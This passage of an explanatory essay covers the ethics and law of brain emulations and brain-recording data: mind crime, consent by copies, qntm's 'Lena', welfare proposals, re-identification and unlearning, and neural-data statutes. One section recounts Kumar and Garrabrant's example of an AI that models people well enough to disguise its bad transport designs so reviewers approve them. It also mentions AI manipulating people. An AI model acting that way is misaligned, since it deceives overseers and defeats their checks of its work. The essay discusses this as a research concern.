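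Good predictions alone don't show that an AI has simulated a whole person. Centaur, for instance, only learned to match people's choices, and an efficient AI would often have methods that need less computation than simulating someone. The risk of wronging a simulated person depends on how the AI gets its answer, which is difficult to check from outside.

Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that could identify some programs as definitely not people and leave the rest undecided. A test that left every program undecided would be safe but useless. A useful one would have to clear some programs that predict people well, without ever clearing a program that is a person. Nobody has such a test. Asking a powerful AI to work out what philosophers would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought might not help, because the AI might simulate the philosophers in enough detail to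 make them people.

Bostrom and Shulman make a similar distinction about fiction. They think a contented digital actor could play a character in pain, as human actors do, but that it would be wrong for the actor to do this by creating a character inside its own mind that really suffered. They accept that regulators may have to monitor an AI's private thoughts to prevent this.

### Should AI avoid modelling people?

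One response is to build AI that knows as little about people as possible. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed more research on this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their reasons include mind crime and the possibility that a system trained to predict people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they expect the latter to add little risk.

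They give more space to checking an AI's work. Their example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. Suppose half its designs are bad, and human reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI knows people well enough to make its bad designs look like its good ones, reviewers approve 90% of both, and only half of the approved designs are good. These figures are invented for illustration. Knowledge of people also makes mistakes in the AI's code more dangerous. A programmer might accidentally reverse the sign of its goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what was intended. This would be much worse in an AI whose goal was about human wishes than in one whose goal was solving puzzles.

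Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes two ways to build such a system. One is an AI that detects when working on a problem is starting to involve modelling a mind, and switches to a set of permitted models. The other is an AI with a fixed design and limited abilities that is not very good at modelling people to begin with.

Building AI without models of people would have serious drawbacks. People want AI to understand vague requests, which takes some knowledge of what they usually mean. An AI can hardly design a transport system without any model of its passengers. People would also find it harder to supervise the AI's thinking, because a system learns about its supervisors from their corrections. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge most of these difficulties and don't regard their arguments as decisive. They suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on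 human text and video, whereas today's leading models have learned from enormous amounts of both. Training on brain data or emulations would depart even further from their suggestion. Some people may hope that it will give AI human values, but it may also make AI better at manipulating people.

### Can a person consent on behalf of her copies?

Suppose a woman signs a form, before her brain is scanned, that lets a developer run as many copies of her as it likes. Each copy will remember signing the form and has some claim to be the person who signed it, just as she will still be that person next year. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities for this sort of reason.

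But the copy soon learns what the work is like, which she didn't know when she consented. Courts don't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, partly because nobody should be able to sign away the chance to change her mind. A copy should therefore be able to withdraw, but this is hard to arrange because it can't go home as a living volunteer would. It would have to be deleted, stored, or kept running at somebody else's expense. At $40,000 an hour, keeping it running would cost about $350 million a year.

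Resetting can also erase a refusal. If a copy objects in its third hour, the operator can restore the state from before it objected and ask again more politely. A right to withdraw would give very little protection unless one copy's refusal applied to every later run from the same file, or an independent person at least had to find out why it refused.

Hanson replies that employers wouldn't need to force anybody. They could copy one suitable worker any number of times, so they could choose the few people who don't mind being copied, working hard and ending after a short task. He expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. His reply has some merit, since Antarctic expeditions also choose people who can bear the isolation, and few people would say this makes their consent worthless.

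The reply is much weaker if the developer produces the willingness. Suppose it tries 10,000 combinations of mood, wording and small edits to the brain, each with a 0.1% chance of getting a yes. The chance of at least one yes is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

When an emulated mind is almost certain to consent before anyone asks, its consent is very little evidence that the treatment is acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that selection could produce compliant minds even without editing. If there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an "enormous exploited underclass".

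Bradley and Saad add that consent must be informed, and an emulation can't give informed consent if its owners systematically deceive it. They also discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's thought experiment about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to dive into the Sun to collect data, which it does joyfully. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial, the probe lacks self-respect and its makers have wronged it by creating it that way. Bradley and Saad think Emma's case is worse because OpenMind can't design her to be willing from the start and has to make her willing through a long process she never agreed to.

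Consent would still carry some moral weight if the volunteer's mind had not been edited, the volunteer knew what the work involved, and the volunteer's copies could refuse and have their refusals honored. Meeting these conditions would also rule out many of the cheapest uses of an emulation.

### "Lena"

qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) is written like an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. The scan, made in 2031, is of a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo Álvarez, and researchers and businesses everywhere come to use the file, MMAcevedo. The title refers to a photograph of the *Playboy* model Lena Forsén. Engineers used it for decades to test image-processing software, without her consent and later against her wishes, as a commenter notes in the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022).

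Acevedo agrees to the scan and at first helps decide how people use it. Then the file spreads without his permission, courts rule that he has no right to control it, and people use it in ways he never imagined when he agreed. He comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted, but by then nobody needs his consent.

The copies can't withdraw either. Each one starts up believing that little time has passed since the scan. According to Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, operators get the best work out of a copy by telling it that the year is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is still alive. The truth distresses the copy and makes it less cooperative. By the 2060s the copies are less useful because they know nothing after 2031, which Mercator compares to a language model with old training data.

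In stickynotememo's forum thread *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader points out that it is odd for operators to persuade every new copy to cooperate when they could do it once and save the result. Real operators would presumably do that, so every later copy would wake up already persuaded and nobody would hear any objections after the first copy's.

The same reader thinks such details miss the point, and the story's author, qntm, agrees. In the 2022 essay "'Lena' isn't about uploading", qntm explained that the story is about labour. It shows a business whose workers' humanity is "abstracted away behind an API", the interface through which one program sends requests to another, so the business no longer has to think about their pay, pensions or lunch breaks. Mercator sees a present-day parallel in AI companies that outsource the labelling of training data to firms that exploit African workers.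 A customer who sends a request and gets back an answer can't tell how the worker is doing, whether the worker is an emulation or a person in another country.

### Proposals for treating digital minds well

Besides virtual painkillers and care for damaged emulations, Sandberg has considered emulations' everyday lives. An emulation needs a virtual body and surroundings, and Gizmodo reports that he thinks researchers may have to improve the surroundings if they are too boring. Gizmodo's reporter goes further and lists rights for emulations, including a right to refuse to take part in experiments and a right to keep their mental states private, which would stop a developer from reading every neuron without permission.

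Bostrom and Shulman hold both the original developer and whoever starts a particular copy responsible. They think a digital mind should be likely to approve of having been created, and that nobody should create one that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom compares creators to parents, who must provide fairly for their children.

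Their most practical suggestion is to save the states of early AI systems, so that developers can take strict safety precautions now and compensate the systems when the danger has passed. This only works if the mind that is compensated is the one that suffered. A state saved at the end of a hard year could fairly receive the compensation. If the developer deleted 1,000 copies and later gave a good life to a mind run from the original file, it would depend on which view of survival is right whether the copies had been compensated. Bradley and Saad say that a gift to one person can't make up for a theft from another. They also doubt that companies would provide much compensation, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives.

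Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child protection services to protect digital minds from abuse. Inspectors would need access to any computer that could hold a digital mind, including privately owned ones. To protect the owner's secrets, the inspector could itself be a short-lived copy of a digital mind, which would report any crime and discard its memory of everything else.

Chomanski doubts that a single powerful protector is the best answer and recommends several competing institutions instead. Emulations are vulnerable because they need computing power to live and may be able to get it from only one owner, who can refuse. If an emulation could move to another host, its owner would have less power over it. However, each new host could make illegal copies, and hosts might compete for employers by offering lower prices and worse conditions for emulations.

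Fully welcoming digital minds would affect people too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, countries will have to restrict the production of voters or give up one person, one vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) argues that some digital minds might benefit much more than humans from the same resources, and so have a stronger claim to them. These are reasons to control how many such minds anyone creates, but they don't justify mistreating the ones that exist.

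Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that would apply before anyone is sure which systems can suffer. It would be calculated by multiplying a score for how strongly a system shows signs of moral status by a score for how badly its owner treats it. An emulation that scored 0.9 for the signs and 0.5 for mistreatment would be taxed ten times as much as an equally mistreated system that scored 0.09 for the signs. But companies would have an incentive to lower their tax by editing an emulation so that it never complained, even if it still suffered. Inspectors would have to be able to detect that edit.

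## What protects people whose brains are recorded for AI?

Unlike an emulation, a living volunteer can stop and go home, and in some places the law lets her have her recordings deleted. How much these options protect her depends on what the recordings reveal and what a company has already done with them.

### What a recording can give away

Brain recordings currently reveal less about people's thoughts than many fear, but they can reveal a lot about health. EEG can't yet tell which of five words someone is silently saying. But *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainWave, a brain foundation model, which means developers can adapt it to many tasks. BrainWave learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five labelled examples because it had already trained on more than 40,000 hours of unlabelled recordings. If a woman's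 brain is recorded while she rates a chatbot, a company might therefore learn from that recording, years later, that she is becoming ill.

Removing a person's name from a brain recording may not hide who they are. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues matched fMRI scans of 126 people at rest to scans of the same people from another day with over 90% accuracy, using only the pattern of activity across brain regions.

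Hanley and colleagues also describe a less direct method, the membership inference attack. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new data. Suppose a headset company trains a model partly on an anonymous archive of epilepsy patients. If the model predicts a new customer's signals unusually well, the company could guess that she is in the archive and has epilepsy. Such attacks have worked on brain-scan models and EEG classifiers, but nobody has demonstrated one on a brain foundation model.

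### Why deleting the file isn't enough

Even after a company deletes a recording from its disks, it can't easily remove the recording's effect on a model trained on it, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

Suppose a model is a single number, *w*, which starts at 0, and training on a recording moves *w* halfway towards that recording's value. A woman's recording, with a value of 10, moves *w* to 5. A man's recording, with a value of 4, then moves *w* to 4.5. If the woman withdraws, the company might try subtracting the 5 that her recording added, which leaves −0.5. But a model trained on the man's recording alone would have ended at 2. The sure way to get 2 is to retrain the model without her recording.

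Retraining a large model every time somebody withdraws would be very expensive. A developer could instead split the recordings into 100 groups, train a separate small model on each and average their predictions, so that a withdrawal would mean retraining only one small model. But each model would have little data to learn from. And if the developer has already published a model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

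### Consent to uses nobody knows about yet

Donoso considers it an advantage of brain data that future discoveries in neuroscience could "retroactively" unlock signals in existing recordings, making them more valuable. This also means nobody can tell a volunteer what she is giving away when she signs the consent form. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on neural data, made the same point to KFF Health News when she asked what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today.

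Medical researchers have long asked people to agree to broad "future research". Hanley and colleagues argue that this was safer when models needed labelled data, because recordings of seizures mostly went into seizure detectors. Foundation models don't need the labels. Temple University Hospital's archive holds EEG from over 14,000 patients, and developers have now trained several foundation models on it. One of them belongs to Emotiv, a headset company that also works in neuromarketing. If a laboratory published a model like this for doctors, a company could adapt it to monitor employees' stress.

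Something similar happened with blood samples from members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona. The donors believed the samples were for diabetes research, but researchers also used them to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010 Arizona State University paid $700,000 and returned the samples.

A volunteer can give informed consent to something limited, such as five years of research on speech, with researchers asking again before any other use, but not to every use that anyone may discover. Hanley and colleagues recommend that researchers state plainly in consent forms when recordings may train general-purpose models, including commercial ones. They also think that if a developer combines datasets, the strictest terms should apply to the whole model for now. This would rule out many uses of old archives, including some that would help patients.

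People often have little power to negotiate. J. Galen Buckwalter, who is paralysed, had 384 electrodes implanted for research in 2024. According to The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight*, he found it easier to decide to have the operation than to give up the right to access and own his data. The Record also reports that a review of 30 companies selling brain-recording devices to consumers found that all but one took possession of their customers' brain data.

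Paid raters might have even less choice. Donoso suggests having people wear EEG headsets while they rate an AI model's answers, and perhaps tracking their eye movements, heart rate and sweating. He expects EEG to add little to the cost, and thinks raters might accept some discomfort if they had fewer ratings to give. He also writes that brain-trained models would almost certainly need stronger consent procedures, clearer rules on privacy and ownership, and a new risk assessment, because most existing safeguards were designed for science and medicine.

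These are sensible conditions, but they don't deal with the employer's power over the rater. A signal that shows doubt about an answer may also show boredom or tiredness, and a manager could use it to decide whom to keep. Raters would be safer if they could refuse the headset without losing work and if managers never saw an individual's signals.

### The law in late 2026

Few of the rules below mention AI training, but some are broad enough to cover it.

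| Rule | What it protects | Does it cover training a model? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution (amended 2021) | Brain activity and information from it | Not by name, but the wording is broad | Individuals, through the courts |
| Colorado (2024) | Measurements of the nervous system, if used for identification | Only if the data is for identifying people | Attorney general and district attorneys |
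| California (2024) | Measurements of the nervous system, but not inferences from other data | Yes, as a use of personal information | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Montana (2025) | Much the same, excluding effects such as breathing rate | Yes, but perhaps only for genetics companies | Attorney general |
| Connecticut (2025) | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Yes | Attorney general |
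| MIND Act (US bill) | Measurements of the nervous system | No, it would order a study | Nobody yet |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Neural data, and other data that reveals mental states | It gives governments advice | Nobody, since it isn't binding |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Any data about an identifiable person, with more protection for health data | Yes | Regulators, and individuals through the courts |
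| EU AI Act | No special category for brain data | In part | National regulators and the EU's AI Office |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's amendment in a 2023 case against Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought a headset, and the company kept his recordings for research in anonymised form. The court ruled that he had not consented to research by accepting the terms as a customer, and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The order covered stored recordings, so it didn't settle what a company must do about a model trained on them.

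The American laws have gaps. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) points out that Colorado's law may cover very little, because it applies to neural data used to identify people, and companies rarely use it that way. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's definition of a company, which may leave out most headset makers. Connecticut's law goes further on training by requiring companies to say in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. It can now also apply to small firms that process sensitive data, according to Katten's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* (2026).

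Vermont became the fifth state with a neural-data law in 2026 (Pluribus News, 2026). The bill, as proposed, let individuals sue (Cooley, *Your Brain, Their Rules*, 2026). Delaware followed with a law that restricts sales of neural data and also treats some inferences as sensitive data (CoastTV, *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware*). California's legislature passed a bill to ban all sales of sensitive personal information, but the governor vetoed it as "a step too far" (Mondaq, *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup*, 2026).

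These state laws do little to protect recordings in hospital and university archives. Federal health-privacy law and research ethics boards protect those recordings at first, but Hanley and colleagues note that the protection ends once an institution removes the identifying details and publishes the data.

European law gives volunteers more protection. Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent and ask for their data to be erased, though there are exceptions for research. The EU's data-protection board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators may in some cases order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The AI Act sets standards for the training data of high-risk systems and makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, but neither rule lets volunteers veto the use of their recordings.

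Newer workplace rules could apply to Donoso's paid raters. The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions from their bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. It counts satisfaction as an emotion, and Zhang and colleagues' EEG decoder detects satisfaction. From January 2027, California will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and the legislature removed employees' right to sue from the bill before passing it, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. An employer might also argue that a headset isn't an AI tool if it only records and the AI training is done later.

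### Two hours of EEG in California

Suppose a Californian start-up pays a woman to wear an EEG headset for two hours in January 2027 while she talks to a chatbot, much as Conduit does. In January 2028 she asks the start-up to delete everything.

California's privacy act might not apply to the start-up. It covers businesses with revenue above about $25 million a year (adjusted for inflation), those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, and those that make half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A start-up with a few thousand volunteers could fall below all three thresholds. The woman would then have to rely mainly on the promises in her consent form.

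If the act applies, her recording clearly counts as neural data, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024) gives EEG as an example. The company normally has 45 days to respond. It must delete the file and tell any company that bought it to do the same. From 2027, the right extends to data collected "from or about" a person, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026), so she could also ask the buyer directly to delete it.

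The company may have grounds to refuse. It can keep data for some published research she agreed to, or for internal uses she would reasonably expect. If the form mentioned AI training, the company would probably argue that she should have expected that use.

It is harder to say whether the model contains the woman's data. California's *AB 1008* (2024) specifies that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems that can output it. If somebody could feed a model a few seconds of her EEG and get back the rest of her recording, the model would seem to contain her data. A decoder that only turns brain signals into text probably wouldn't, even though her recording helped to train it. Hanley and colleagues say it is still unknown whether anyone could extract recordings from brain foundation models in this way, and the woman couldn't test the start-up's model without access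 to it.

If the company refuses, she can complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general. The act doesn't let her sue over the refusal, because it allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. She could sue for breach of contract if her form promised deletion, so she should check before she puts on the headset whether that promise covers models trained on her recordings.

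### Does brain data need laws of its own?

Victory argues that laws based on the nervous system are likely to be either too broad or too narrow. Typing depends on signals from the brain, so a broad definition could cover every keyboard. California therefore excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. But the law then treats stress inferred from EEG differently from stress inferred from heart rate, breathing and tone of voice, even though the second inference may be more accurate. The pauses before typing errors in Brain2Qwerty are another example of non-neural information.

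Supporters can reply that a person has less control over a brain recording. Rainey, McGillivray and colleagues note in *Data and Consent Issues with Neural Recording Devices* that people may produce this data involuntarily, unlike a name or address. Someone typing a message can leave things out, but someone wearing EEG electrodes can't hold back the signs of a disease she doesn't know she has. But her heart rate and the tremor in her voice may also reveal the disease, so this is an argument for protecting all data that people can't control.

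Regulating what companies do with the data, whichever sensor it comes from, would probably be better. California's new employment law partly does this by restricting the inference of emotions as well as the collection of neural data. A similar rule could require companies to get separate permission before training a general-purpose model on any recording of someone's body. Until such rules exist, the neural-data laws are still useful because they give some volunteers a right to object.

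### Who would protect a copy?

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so the first person whose brain a laboratory scans in enough detail to emulate it would probably be dead. Most privacy law wouldn't protect that person. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, though individual European countries can protect it. American research rules define a human subject as a living individual. US federal privacy protection for medical records lasts for 50 years after death, but it binds only healthcare organisations and the firms that work for them.

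The neural-data laws wouldn't help much either. California's law protects measurements of the nervous system's activity, but a map of a dead brain shows its structure. If somebody ran the map as an emulation, the activity would take place in a computer, which isn't a consumer's nervous system.

Laws on body donation cover the physical brain. American states let people donate their bodies for research, and Britain requires consent before anyone stores or uses a dead person's tissue for most research. But the British law doesn't cover images, including brain scans. And whoever wrote a consent form allowing "research" on a brain almost certainly didn't consider that the brain might be emulated on a computer.

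It is also unclear who would own the file. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a leukaemia patient didn't own the cells that his doctor had used to create a valuable cell line. But it let him sue the doctor for not disclosing his own research and financial interests. By analogy, a dead woman's family might be able to sue a laboratory for hiding its plans from her, but they would struggle to claim the scan as property. She would be better protected if, while alive, she had signed a contract that said who may run the scan and named someone with the power and money to enforce it.

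All these rules concern the person who was scanned, whose interests can conflict with the copy's. Suppose scanning became harmless and a living woman in Europe had a copy made. Under the GDPR, the file would be her personal data, so she could ask the company to erase it without anyone having to consult the copy.

The copy couldn't go to court itself. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A court might not call an emulated human "artificial intelligence", but even in states without such laws it would have little reason to recognise the emulation as a person, since the law generally reserves that status for human beings and organisations such as companies.

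However, the law can protect things that aren't legal persons. Animals aren't legal persons in Utah, but cruelty to them is a crime there. American states also let owners leave money in trust for a pet's care, with a human to enforce the terms. Legislatures could make it an offence to torment an emulation, or to run a human brain scan as an emulation without permission, before deciding whether emulations are people.
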